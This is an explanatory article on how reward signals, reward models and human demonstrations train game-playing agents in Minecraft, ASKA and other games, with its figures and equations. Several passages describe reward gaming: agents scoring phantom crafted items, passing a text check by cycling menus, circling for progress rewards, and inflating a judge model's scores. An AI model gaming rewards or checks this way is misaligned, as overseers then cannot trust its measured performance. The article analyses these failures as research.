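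A high $\rho$ kept the agent too close to human behaviour to pursue the reward properly, while a low $\rho$ didn't protect its skills. Baker and colleagues therefore started $\rho$ at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each round of training, so that it fell to roughly 0.027 after about 4,000 rounds. This kept the agent close to human behaviour while it learned the early steps and gave it more freedom later.

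The penalty also changed how the agent explored. RL often includes a bonus for acting unpredictably, so that an agent that hasn't learned which actions earn rewards tries many different ones. But random key presses achieve little in Minecraft. With the KL penalty, such an agent does roughly what a person would do, which makes it more likely to reach a place where the next reward is available.

Without the penalty, the agent stopped improving after about 100,000 games and collected only the four items that the early-game model could obtain before RL. A wooden pickaxe was worth a full point in both runs, but this agent had apparently lost the skills needed to make one before it could earn that point.

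The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the penalty's effect, because the run without it also used a learning rate about one-seventh as high, so each update changed the network less. Baker and colleagues chose that rate as the best of five they tried. At the standard rate, the agent without the penalty didn't even learn to collect logs. The researchers suspect the penalty allowed faster learning by preventing sudden, damaging changes to the policy.

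### Why the broad model never smelted iron

The agent that started from the broad cloned policy learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces, but it never learned to make an ingot. To smelt iron, it had to open the furnace, put the ore and fuel in the right slots with the mouse, and wait. Three ingots were worth four points, as much as an iron pickaxe, so the reward for smelting wasn't especially small.

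Baker and colleagues think the agent was too unlikely to smelt iron even when it had everything it needed. RL can reinforce only what the agent does. Suppose it has ore and a furnace in 500,000 games, and its chance of smelting an ingot is one in 10 million in each game. The expected number of successes is 0.05, so there is about a 95% chance that the whole training run contains none. Doubling the reward for ingots would change nothing in such a run. If the chance were one in 1,000, the agent would have about 500 successes to learn from.

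The early-game policy was a better starting point for RL than the policy fine-tuned on house-building recordings, even though only the house-building policy could already make stone tools. In a preliminary comparison, the house-building policy earned more reward at first, but the early-game policy overtook it after about 800,000 games and showed signs of smelting iron. A policy's success before RL therefore doesn't reliably predict how much it will achieve with RL, and its occasional behavior when given the right materials may matter more.

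In 2026, Dharna and colleagues, including Jeff Clune, who had also worked on the 2022 experiment, added another explanation for the broad model's failure. If a Minecraft player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item can appear in the inventory without being made. The player can't use this phantom item, but the reward function counted it. The agent that started from the broad model learned to collect points for phantom crafting tables, and without a real table it couldn't make a pickaxe.

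The agent that started from the early-game model didn't do this. The researchers suspect it had a stronger habit of making the items properly, because its training videos repeatedly showed people doing so.

The two accounts partly conflict. Dharna and colleagues say the broad-model agent failed to learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe, while the 2022 paper reports that it reached iron ore. Phantom crafting can't explain the ore, because Minecraft has no recipe for it. It might explain some of the furnaces, and the agent would earn the point for a phantom furnace but couldn't smelt anything in it. Neither paper reports checking for this. The low chance of smelting and the faulty item count could both have contributed.

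### Practising in an imagined game

Baker and colleagues' RL agents needed over a million games of practice. Hafner and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent could learn to get diamonds from a fixed set of recordings alone. Learning this way would be useful for robots, since a half-trained robot can do damage while it practises. They used 2,541 hours of Minecraft recordings that Baker and colleagues had collected from contractors, with the contractors' actual key presses and mouse movements.

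They first trained a world model, a network that predicts the next image from the previous images and the player's actions. If the player attacks a block, for example, the world model has to generate images of the block breaking. An agent can then play inside the world model instead of the real game.

To test the accuracy of Dreamer 4's world model, Hafner and colleagues had a person attempt 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall and riding a boat. The person could complete 14, compared with five in the best of the earlier Minecraft world models they tested. Dreamer 4's world model still made mistakes. It could use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the inventory sometimes became unclear or changed.

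An imagined game also has no inventory for a program to check, only generated images. So Hafner and colleagues had to teach the network to predict rewards. The contractors' recordings came with a log of game events, such as when the player mined a log or crafted a stone pickaxe. The team chose 20 kinds of event as tasks and labelled the recordings with a reward whenever the player completed one. The network then learned to predict both the player's actions and these rewards by minimising

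$$-\sum_{n=0}^{8} \log p_\theta(a_{t+n} \mid h_t) \;-\; \sum_{n=0}^{8} \log p_\theta(r_{t+n} \mid h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the network's internal description of the situation and the current task at step $t$. The left-hand sum is behaviour cloning, extended to predict the next eight actions as well as the current one. The right-hand sum trains the network to predict the rewards $r$ over the same steps.

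The part that predicts rewards is a reward model, a trained model that scores behaviour in place of a hand-written reward. Here, the model detected success in images, but people still decided what counted as success when they chose the events that produced its training labels.

In the RL stage, the agent started from moments in the recordings and continued playing inside the world model. The reward model scored what happened, and another part of the network estimated the rewards that would come after the imagined sequence ended. Training made actions more likely if they led to better results than expected and less likely if they led to worse ones.

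This update ignored how much better or worse the result was, so a task could not dominate training just because its rewards were larger. The 20 tasks therefore didn't need carefully balanced reward values like those in the 2022 experiment.

Dreamer 4 also used a KL penalty, but in the opposite direction:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{prior}}(a \mid s)}$$

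Here $\pi_{\text{prior}}$ is a frozen copy of the cloned policy and $s$ is the imagined situation. If the cloned policy opens a furnace 1% of the time and the new policy never does, this sum is only 0.01. It becomes large when the new policy often does something that the cloned policy almost never does. Hafner and colleagues chose this direction to keep the agent's behaviour reasonable. This may help especially in an imagined game, because the world model has learned only from human play and may be wrong about what happens when someone plays very differently.

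### What the reward added to Dreamer 4

Hafner and colleagues tested the agents in 1,000 real games of an hour each. The three agents below were all built on a world model trained on the contractors' recordings. The first had no task input. The second was trained to copy the recordings with the current task as an extra input, so the testers could tell it what to do next. The third, Dreamer 4, was the second agent after RL in the imagined game.

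| Item | Cloning without tasks | Cloning with tasks | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 92.6% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Planks | 91.6% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| Crafting table | 90.6% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| Stick | 90.1% | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| Wooden pickaxe | 77.3% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
| Cobblestone | 77.4% | 97.2% | 95.9% |
| Stone pickaxe | 38.4% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 22.0% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Furnace | 28.0% | 51.1% | 58.1% |
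| Iron ingot | 1.2% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.1% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The last two columns show that the reward made almost no difference to the early items, which the cloned agent already obtained in nearly every game. It helped more with later items, which the cloned agent often failed to obtain. Dreamer 4 made iron pickaxes 1.7 times as often as the cloned agent and found diamonds in about seven of the 1,000 games, while the cloned agent found none.

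This isolates the effect of the reward fairly well. During the RL stage, Hafner and colleagues changed only the small parts of the network that choose actions and estimate future rewards, and the agent got no new recordings or practice in the real game.

RL also made the agent faster. In successful runs, Dreamer 4 took an average of 13.3 minutes to make an iron pickaxe, compared with 17.0 for the cloned agent. A cloned policy learns people's detours along with their skills. RL strongly favored speed because Dreamer 4's discount multiplied a reward by 0.997 for each step of delay, halving its value about every 11.5 seconds.

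Such a steep discount also makes a distant diamond almost worthless at the start of a game. The 20 tasks gave the agent closer targets. During the test, a fixed script of 25 steps determined which one it pursued. The script began with 10 logs, 20 planks and a crafting table, and it moved on only after the agent had done each step the required number of times.

The task input improved results more than the reward did. It raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 0.1% to 16.9%, and RL then raised it to 29.0%. The script also avoided the 2022 reward's problem with abandoned crafting tables, because it included steps for making and placing a new table at the wood, stone and iron stages.

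Pre-training the world model was just as important. A policy given the same task input but trained from scratch to copy the recordings made an iron pickaxe in only 0.6% of games. Learning to predict what happens in Minecraft apparently helped the agent choose actions.

### Someone still wrote the list

In both experiments, pre-training made it sufficient to reward the agent for a simple list of milestones. Nobody had to reward it for facing a tree, aiming at the trunk or holding down the attack button, because it had learned enough of this from people to reach the first milestones and start collecting rewards.

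But the lists came from people who knew how to play Minecraft. They knew that a player needs a furnace to smelt iron and must find iron before mining diamonds. The agent had learned the actions between these milestones during pre-training. It then learned from the milestone rewards which of its many skills to use next.

Researchers still write such lists. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (October 2026) describes a Minecraft experiment with a reward for making an iron pickaxe. The reward gives points for 12 kinds of event, up to a total of 140. A stone pickaxe earns 20 points and an iron pickaxe 30, whereas in Baker and colleagues' list the stone pickaxe was worth only a quarter as much as the iron one. Both lists follow the same route through the game, but their point values depend on the designers' judgement.

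An agent can also use a list of milestones without a reward. Ryu and colleagues tested Mirror, which follows videos generated by a separate model, on the same diamond task. One version learned from recorded key presses, with no reward and no practice in the game. It found diamonds in 5.5% of 128 games, nearly eight times Dreamer 4's rate. The two agents differ in too many ways to show that the reward was useless. For instance, Mirror's video model has 14 billion parameters, while Dreamer 4 has two billion in total. But better pre-training can evidently help an agent more than adding a reward helped Dreamer 4.

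Mirror's video model could plan tasks that last a few minutes, but it could not order the steps of an hour-long search for diamonds. Ryu and colleagues therefore wrote a planner that checks the agent's inventory, its health, and whether a menu is open, then gives the video model its next goal in words. They put their knowledge of the game into these goals instead of a reward.

After about 140 hours of practice, the version that learns the controls by playing made a stone pickaxe in 72.7% of games and an iron pickaxe in 15.6%, but it never found a diamond. Its imperfect actions often led to situations that people rarely get into. The video model was trained on only a few hours of play for each of the later milestones and couldn't always show a way to recover.

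In another test, Ryu and colleagues replaced the video model's predictions with images of what Baker and colleagues' RL-trained agent would do next. Mirror then learned to get diamonds after about 80 hours of practice. Mirror received no reward itself, but the agent it followed had learned its skills from the 2022 list of hand-written rewards.

General AI models can now work out the milestones themselves, at least with easier controls. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents a one-paragraph instruction to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The instruction contained no strategy or list of steps. The agents divided up the work, wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

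These agents used Mineflayer, a software library that lets a program read a player's surroundings and inventory and order actions such as walking, digging and crafting. They therefore didn't need to interpret the screen or have the mouse and keyboard skills that earlier agents had learned from recordings. Ryu and colleagues expect the two approaches to complement each other, with a general model choosing the next milestone and a video model showing how to reach it.

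## Can the reward be written for practice games instead of the real one?

The milestone rewards for diamonds depended on Minecraft's internal records, which show what the player is carrying. Most commercial games don't give researchers that access. Researchers always have it in practice games, which are simple games they build for training, so they can score the player in a few lines of code. If aiming, steering and dodging work in much the same way across games, an agent could learn them in practice games, where rewards are easy to write, and then use them in a game that has no reward.

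Ouyang and colleagues tried this with Player-1 in late 2026. They trained two general vision-language models to copy human play, then trained them by RL in 16 practice games. Neither model received a reward in Minecraft, the main test.

### A small amount of human play

The demonstrations came from 172 games but totaled only 16.4 hours, in 6,044 short recordings, compared with the 70,000 hours that Baker and colleagues' policy was trained to imitate. Most of Player-1's knowledge of the world came from its base models, two versions of Qwen3.5 with 9 billion and 35 billion parameters.

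Another AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, wrote a goal for each recording and a reason for each action. For the reasons, it was given only the current and earlier images, so they couldn't be based on what happened next. All the actions came from the human player.

This stage mainly taught the models a new set of controls. A model that operates a computer usually clicks on a point or taps a key. In a game it also has to hold keys down, turn the camera by a certain amount, and do several of these things at once. Many games use the left mouse button to attack, but it made up less than 1% of the inputs in the original recordings, so Ouyang and colleagues showed the models such rare actions more often.

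Some of the recordings came from Baker and colleagues' Minecraft collection, so the agent had already copied people playing Minecraft, even though the game was new to the reward stage.

### Rewards for sixteen simple games

The practice games fall into five groups:

| Type of game | Number | Example of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Aiming | 2 | 1 point per target hit, plus a bonus of 0.1 for precision |
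| Combat | 5 | 1 point per hit or kill, minus 0.5 for damage |
| Driving | 4 | 1 point per checkpoint or coin |
| Navigation | 4 | 1 point per goal reached or coin |
| Menus | 1 | 3 points for crafting the right item, 2 for equipping it |

Each game $e$ keeps a running score $S_e$, and the reward for an action is the change in that score:

$$r_{e,t} = S_e(s_{t+1}) - S_e(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the game's full internal state at step $t$. The program that computes the reward reads this state, but the agent sees only a screenshot and a description of the task and controls. It has to learn to play from screenshots, as it will in a real game.

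Even rules this short include decisions about how to play. In the sword duel, an agent that takes one unit of damage for every hit it lands still gains half a point each time, so the reward favours attacking even when the agent gets hurt. Training a careful fighter would require a larger penalty for damage.

Ouyang and colleagues broadened the agent's experience by varying the colours, lighting, camera position, layout and controls between episodes. For example, the same mouse movement could turn the view by 80% to 120% of the normal amount. They don't report a run without this variation, so we don't know how much it affected the results.

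### Putting the games on one scale

A good episode might be worth three points in one game and 30 in another. If the agent trained on the raw numbers, the second game would dominate. RL usually works with advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than the agent had expected. Ouyang and colleagues rescaled the advantages separately for each game:

$$\widetilde{A} = \frac{A - \mu_e}{\sqrt{\sigma_e^2 + \epsilon}}$$

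Here $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the mean and variance of the advantages from game $e$ in the current batch, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number to prevent division by zero. If three actions in a driving game have advantages of −2, 0 and 2, and three in a crafting game have −20, 0 and 20, both sets become −1, 0 and 1.

So the designers didn't have to decide how many checkpoints a crafted item is worth, but they still had to balance the points within each game. Games with longer episodes also still had more influence because they contributed more actions to each batch.

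Training ran for 51,200 episodes (200 rounds of 256), each with at most 50 actions. Baker and colleagues' RL run in Minecraft took about 1.4 million ten-minute games.

### What happened in Minecraft

The test used the same 300 combat and item tasks on which several earlier agents had done badly.

| Model and tasks | Base model | After copying people | After practice games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, combat | 11.8% | 12.5% | 52.3% |
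| 9B, obtaining items | 4.1% | 6.6% | 10.4% |
| **9B, all tasks** | 9.2% | 10.5% | 38.3% |
| 35B, combat | 8.7% | 30.3% | 55.6% |
| 35B, obtaining items | 6.0% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| **35B, all tasks** | 7.8% | 23.4% | 41.0% |

The smaller model's success rate more than tripled after the practice games. The model also became more reliable. The number of tasks on which it succeeded in at least half of its eight attempts at each rose from 20 to 136. The best earlier agent in the comparison, GameScaling-27B, had an overall success rate of 23.3%.

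Unlike GameScaling, Player-1 kept nearly all of its general knowledge. The 9B version scored within a point of its base model on text problems and slightly higher on programming.

### Neither stage was enough alone

To separate the two stages, Ouyang and colleagues used a fixed set of 100 of the Minecraft tasks, with three attempts at each. The 9B model succeeded in 17.7% of attempts after copying people and in 16.7% if it skipped the copying and went straight to the practice games. With both, it succeeded in 51.7%. (These tasks seem to be easier than the full set, so the numbers are comparable only with each other.)

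Copying raised the 9B model's score by only just over one point in the earlier table, but it prepared the model for RL. The model that skipped it had trouble coordinating the new controls, and practice couldn't strengthen key combinations that it rarely produced properly. After copying, 65% of the model's actions in the practice games already combined several inputs, and within 100 rounds of RL the share rose to 93%, although the rewards included no bonus for combining inputs. Baker and colleagues' agents had also shown in 2022 that how well a policy plays before RL is a poor guide to how much RL can add.

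Ouyang and colleagues also varied the number of practice games while keeping the total at 25,600 episodes. With only two games, a 2D shooter and a 3D navigation game, the model reached 39.3% on the 100 tasks. With all 16 it reached 51.7%, even though it spent an eighth as much time on each game. The two simple games produced nearly two-thirds of the improvement that all 16 did.

The researchers conclude that variety, not more practice alone, drives the transfer to new games. The experiment only partly supports this, because the larger sets also contained games that were more like the test. The sets of two and four games had no sword fighting. The set of eight added a sword duel, and the full set added a spear duel and a melee arena. A run with 16 varied games and no hand-to-hand combat would help show whether variety matters or whether the agent just needs to practise games like the test.

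### Fighting improved far more than gathering

For both models, about 95% of the overall gain in Minecraft came from the combat tasks, which make up two-thirds of the test. The overall score therefore favours an agent that has practised fighting. If combat and gathering had counted equally, the 9B model would have scored about 31% instead of 38%. Both versions of Player-1 were still worse at obtaining items than GameScaling-27B, which had learned from recordings without a reward stage.

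This is roughly what one would expect from the rewards. Seven of the 16 games reward aiming or fighting. The Minecraft combat tasks suit these games, since the agent may start with a sword, shield and armour and only has to find the creature and hit it. None of the practice games appears to reward anything like breaking a block. At the speed used in the test, a player normally needs 60 consecutive attack actions to get a log by hand, but a practice episode ended after 50 actions. An agent could do very well in all 16 games without learning to stand still and hold down a button that long.

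The match isn't perfect, though. One practice game is about crafting, and it doesn't seem to have helped much with obtaining items. The results from ViZDoom, the research version of Doom, are odder. The scores below are scaled separately for each map, and 1 is not a maximum:

| ViZDoom maps | 9B before practice | 9B after | 35B before practice | 35B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise shooting | 0.44 | 1.08 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
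| Reaching a goal | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Killing many enemies | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Surviving | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The smaller model got much better at precise shooting but worse on the maps where it has to move around and kill as many enemies as possible, even though several practice games reward that. The larger model got slightly worse at reaching goals, despite practicing on four navigation games. Rewarding a skill in practice games evidently doesn't guarantee that it improves in another game.

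In the browser games of the GameWorld test, practice raised progress by only three points for the 9B model and four for the larger one. Ouyang and colleagues also show the 9B model walking around, getting into a car and driving in Watch Dogs 2, a commercial game it had never seen. This demonstration is encouraging, but they don't give a success rate for it.

### One rule for 100,000 tasks

If practice mostly improves the skills it rewards, one remedy is to reward more skills. Writing a new game for each skill would be slow. In *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*, Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025) instead automatically generated about 100,000 practice tasks in Minecraft itself.

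The program puts the agent at a random place, chooses a nearby object, and takes a picture from a different viewpoint with that object outlined. The agent has to find the object and then approach, break, use or attack it. A single rule supplies the reward by checking the simulator for changes to the object, so the same code can score a broken block in a forest and an arrow that hits a sheep.

After copying human play, the agent succeeded in 7% of tasks on average, and RL raised this to 28%. Success at archery rose from less than 1% to 28%, so the agent's rare early successes were enough for it to learn from by trial and error. Policies without pre-training failed, and training without a KL penalty eventually collapsed, much as in Baker and colleagues' experiment.

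The form of the instruction also mattered. Cai and colleagues gave the same RL training to STEVE-1, which takes instructions in words, and its success rate stayed close to zero. They think words are too vague to direct an agent to a particular object that is far away or hidden. If so, the agent rarely reaches the right object, and the reward has almost nothing to reinforce.

Some of the improvement carried over to other 3D worlds and to a small robot car, whose success at finding a ball rose by up to 41%. But the car sometimes hit obstacles, and it often failed when the target was more than a short distance away. Because the method needs a simulator that reports what happened to each object, it usually can't run inside a commercial game, though it can provide practice for one.

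### Paying for distance

Sometimes a real game exposes one number that is almost good enough. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Odysseus*, trained a vision-language model on Super Mario Land, a 1989 platform game in which the player mostly runs to the right. They read Mario's horizontal position $x_t$ from the game's memory and used the change as the reward:

$$r_t = x_{t+1} - x_t$$

Before RL, they trained the model on about 5,000 images from two walkthrough videos. Another AI model had described each image and suggested an action, so this stage used human play for its scenery and not for its key presses. The table shows the average distance covered in the five levels used for RL:

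| Training | Average distance |
|---|---|
| None | 270 |
| Copying only | 262 |
| Reward only | 1,355 |
| Copying, then reward | 1,512 |
| Maximum possible | 2,316 |

Here the reward worked well without any copying, unlike in Player-1, probably because an untrained model can earn it immediately by pressing "right" and earns a little more with each further step. The test was also easier in one respect, because the agent played the levels it had practised.

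The agent improved most when it started at the beginning of its training levels, where it got 5.6 times as far as the base model. When Shi and colleagues started it at 50 hand-picked points in the same levels, it did 32.2% better than the base model. It did 41.5% better in five levels it had not trained on, and 23.1% better in the 32 levels of Super Mario Bros., a different game in the same series. Starting partway through a level leaves less distance to gain, which may partly explain the smaller gains.

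These gains are relative, which can make a small improvement sound large. Bredis, Dereka and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Training with Reinforcement Learning in Synthetic Worlds*, report a 50% gain on a set of video games after training a model by RL on simulated household tasks, but its score rose from 3.9% to 6.0%. If the Mario agent's base model covered 270 units in the new levels too, a 41.5% gain would add 112 units in levels more than 2,000 units long.

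Distance is a sensible reward for this game. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, they add up to Mario's final position minus his starting position, so he can't increase the total by running back and forth, as the boat in CoastRunners did by circling. But the model's instructions also included collecting coins and power-ups when safe and eventually rescuing Princess Daisy, and the reward covers none of this. An agent that ignored every coin and power-up would lose no reward unless one of them would have helped it get further.

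The reward would fail more seriously in a game where the player has to turn back. Shi and colleagues multiplied rewards by 0.95 for each turn of delay. Suppose Mario is stuck at a wall and the only way on is to run left for $n$ turns, after which he can run right forever. At a constant speed of $v$ units per turn, the detour is worth

$$\frac{v}{1-0.95}\left(2 \times 0.95^{\,n} - 1\right)$$

This is negative once $n$ reaches 14. A turn without a jump lasts a twelfth of a second, so the agent earns more by standing at the wall if the detour takes more than about 1.2 seconds. A discount closer to 1 would allow longer detours, but no discount would make distance a useful reward in a game like Minecraft, where walking in one direction achieves nothing in particular.

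### Who writes the practice games?

People designed Player-1's 16 games and their scoring. The earlier *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent trained partly on browser games written by language models. Short scripts computed the reward from each game's score, level and remaining lives. On 15 games from the researchers' own collection, RL raised the agent's average from 44% to 60% of the human score, although the agent got worse at three of them. It also played six games from an outside test reasonably well, but the report gives no pre-RL scores on that test, so we can't tell how much the practice helped there.

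In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had one language model write practice environments, including the reward code, and then learn to solve them. Rewarding the model for solving its own tasks could lead it to write trivial ones, and rewarding it for failing could lead it to write impossible ones. Liu and colleagues therefore had the model write a hint for each environment and rewarded it, as the designer, for how much the hint improved its results. This gives little reward for trivial tasks, where the hint isn't needed, or for impossible ones, where it doesn't help.

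With this method, a 30-billion-parameter model scored an average of 5.3 points higher on eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and reasoning than with the best fixed set of environments. The environments were all text, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could write practice games that teach an agent to aim or chop down a tree.

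## Can a model supply the reward instead of a programmer?

The programs that scored the practice games in the last section needed access to each game's internal state. A model that scores the screen image wouldn't need this access, so it could in principle supply a reward in any game that a person can watch. Researchers were training reward models well before today's vision-language models.

### Fitting a reward to people's choices

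In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person replaces the game's score. The person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour, $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, and picks the better one. A network $\hat r$ learns to score each step so that the totals agree with these choices. The method turns the totals into a probability that the person prefers the first clip:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

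Here $o_t$ and $a_t$ are what the agent saw and did at step $t$ of each clip. If the first clip totals 3 points and the second totals 2, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 73%. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make people's choices more probable, using the same negative-logarithm penalty as behaviour cloning. The agent then trains by RL on $\hat r$, people compare clips of its new behaviour, and the cycle repeats. The network scores all of the play, of which people judge only a small sample.

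The choices reveal only differences in reward between clips. If both clips have the same length, adding a point to every step doesn't change the probability of choosing either one. But an agent that earned an extra point at every step would have a reason to keep the game going, so the designers still have to decide where to set zero.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined a reward model trained on human preferences with recorded human play. Without the games' own rewards, the agent beat an imitation baseline in seven of nine Atari games and surpassed human performance in two. The paper also reports cases of reward hacking.

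### Replacing the person with a model

MineCLIP, the 2022 model that STEVE-1 later used to describe goals, offered a way to do without the human judge. The similarity between its list of numbers for a sentence, $u$, and its list for a short clip, $v$, can serve as a reward:

$$r = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A model could reward an agent told to milk a cow based on how closely the agent's recent play resembles videos in which people talk about milking cows. A programmer then wouldn't have to write code that checks the inventory for milk. But the model's scores are noisy and depend heavily on how the goal is worded, and a cow in the middle of the screen might score nearly as well as a cow being milked.

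Motif, a 2023 method, used text instead of images. It was tested in NetHack, which describes many events in short messages. A language model read pairs of these messages and chose the one it considered better, and a reward model learned from its choices much as it would from a person's. *VLMs for Videogame Data Annotation* (Schmid and Frosio, 2026) notes that adding this reward to the game's own reward produced a better policy. Motif needs a game that describes its events in text, which many games don't do.

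Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to images in *VLM-AR3L*. They showed a vision-language model two screenshots and a goal, asked which screenshot was closer to the goal, and trained two reward models on the answers. One scores a single image, and the other compares the current image with one from a few steps earlier, giving +1 for clear progress, −1 for a clear step backwards, and 0 if its confidence is low.

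The comparison helps in tasks where no single image is best. In one test, the agent had to keep moving clockwise around a closed loop. It failed to learn from scores for single images, since if every position had to score higher than the one before it, the starting point would have to score higher than itself. It succeeded with comparisons. But rewards for apparent progress no longer have to cancel out over a round trip, as they do with the safe form of shaping described earlier. If the model mistook circling for progress, the agent could collect rewards by circling forever.

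Chen and colleagues also trained agents on four Minecraft tasks with different rewards. The table gives the agents' success rates:

| Reward | Fight a spider | Milk a cow | Shear a sheep | Hunt a cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, with intermediate steps | 99% | 38% | 67% | 58% |
| Hand-written, success only | 84% | 37% | 47% | 15% |
| MineCLIP similarity | 11% | 31% | 20% | 9% |
| Model's choices, single images only | 53% | 50% | 47% | 29% |
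| Model's choices, both reward models | 85% | 95% | 70% | 52% |

The combined reward did about as well as the detailed hand-written one on two tasks, worse on the spider task and much better on the milking task. The averages come from only three training runs, and the team tested the best checkpoint from each, so small differences mean little. But a hand-written reward doesn't set an upper limit on performance, because people can write a poor one.

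MineCLIP probably scored low because it is inaccurate. When Chen and colleagues tested models on 100 pairs of images per task, MineCLIP chose correctly 39% to 56% of the time, about what random guessing would achieve. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, chose correctly 76% to 82% of the time. MineCLIP was built for short video clips, so testing it on images may not have been entirely fair.

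### Human play and written checks in SIMA 2

DeepMind's SIMA 2 learned first from human play, then from hand-written checks, and finally from a model's judgement. It is a fine-tuned version of Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. It takes the screen and an instruction as input and outputs key presses and mouse movements as text.

The human play came from three research simulations and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim. Some people played freely and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, one watching the screen and giving instructions while the other carried them out. Working in pairs takes twice as many people, but it guarantees that the instruction came before the actions, whereas players who describe their actions afterwards may name a goal they never had.

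DeepMind then trained the agent by RL in the same ten environments. Each task consisted of a saved game, an instruction and a program that checked for success. Contractors explored from random points in the games and suggested things to do nearby. The researchers also ran these programs on the recordings of human play, and when a program detected a success, they paired it with a saved game from around that moment to make a new task. They dropped tasks that people couldn't finish within the time limit. The recordings therefore supplied RL tasks as well as behaviour to copy, but people still had to write the checks, and some tasks had shaped rewards.

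For its tests in the commercial games, *SIMA 2* often uses the on-screen text checks described earlier. DeepMind's older tests counted a success as soon as the right text appeared, so an agent told to open the map could pass by flicking through every menu until the map briefly appeared.

The newer requirement is that the text stay on screen for several seconds, which is more likely if the agent stops when it has finished. Some tests also limit how many actions the agent may take after succeeding. These changes lowered the measured success rate of the older agent, SIMA 1. Even a simple check, then, may need correcting after people have seen what it wrongly accepts.

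In the ten training environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced human players. It was weaker in combat and resource gathering. The comparison can't show how much the RL contributed, because SIMA 2 also had a much more capable base model.

Without the gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in only 3.2% of the automatically checked tasks in these environments and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%, even after DeepMind had worked on their prompts. In late 2025, general knowledge alone was not enough to control a character in a 3D game.

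### Two games it had not trained on

DeepMind kept two games, ASKA and Minecraft, out of both the copying and the RL. ASKA, a Viking survival game in which the player builds a village, had been on sale only since June 2024, so Gemini's training data was unlikely to include much about it. The training data must have included a great deal about Minecraft. The Minecraft test had 50 kinds of task, each with 15 starting worlds.

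SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points above SIMA 1's in both Minecraft and ASKA. In Minecraft, SIMA 1 completed only two kinds of task, collecting dirt and fighting spiders, while SIMA 2 completed 26 kinds at least once. In ASKA, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up something beside it.

These tasks were hard for people too. Players who knew other video games but had never played Minecraft or ASKA succeeded in about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of the ASKA tasks on their first attempts. DeepMind used first attempts because people learned so quickly that they stopped being beginners after two or three tasks. SIMA 2 doesn't improve this way while it plays, so it needs further training to get better at a new game.

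### Gemini sets the tasks and marks the results

For that further training, DeepMind used Gemini for two jobs that people had done before. One Gemini model looks at the game and suggests a task that SIMA 2 can probably do from there. SIMA 2 attempts the task, and a second Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trains on its own scored attempts.

The scores follow a written rubric that covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The researchers collected a small set of videos for which people had said which of two attempts was better, then adjusted the prompt until Gemini's scores agreed with those preferences. Unlike the 2017 method, which trained a reward network on people's choices, this one used them to refine the instructions for an existing model.

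DeepMind first tried this in ASKA with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries, putting out a campfire and opening a workshop hut's menu. At first the agent scored 50 or more on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of training it did so on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for several hours.

The researchers then let Gemini choose the tasks, but told it to focus on skills that matter for progress in the game. It could also see which skills had low scores and assign more practice in them. For example, ASKA's crafting menu looks quite unlike the menus in the training games, and the agent learned to use it only after a lot of practice. When people later guided the agent through the early game with instructions, it built a shelter within an hour. The original SIMA 2 did not get nearly that far.

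The last test used Genie 3, a model that generates a world as the agent moves through it. The agent practised in city scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. A program can't inspect a generated world like this one or Dreamer 4's imagined Minecraft, so a judge that works from images is especially useful.

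### Did the agent really improve?

In its announcement of *SIMA 2*, DeepMind describes this as learning in new games "exclusively through self-directed play" after an initial stage of human demonstrations. This is accurate in the sense that nobody recorded new demonstrations in ASKA for the agent to copy. It is harder to tell how much the agent improved.

The same judge scored the agent during training and in the results. If the judge makes mistakes, an agent trained on its scores can raise them either by doing the task better or by doing more of what the judge wrongly scores highly. This applies to both the fixed tasks in ASKA and the Genie 3 worlds. The natural landscapes show that the gains carry over to new scenes, but a habit that earns undeserved scores might carry over as well.

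The comparison with people has the same problem. A player who pauses to look around before putting out the campfire completes the task but may lose points for being indirect. An agent trained on the rubric could therefore outscore an experienced player without being better at ASKA.

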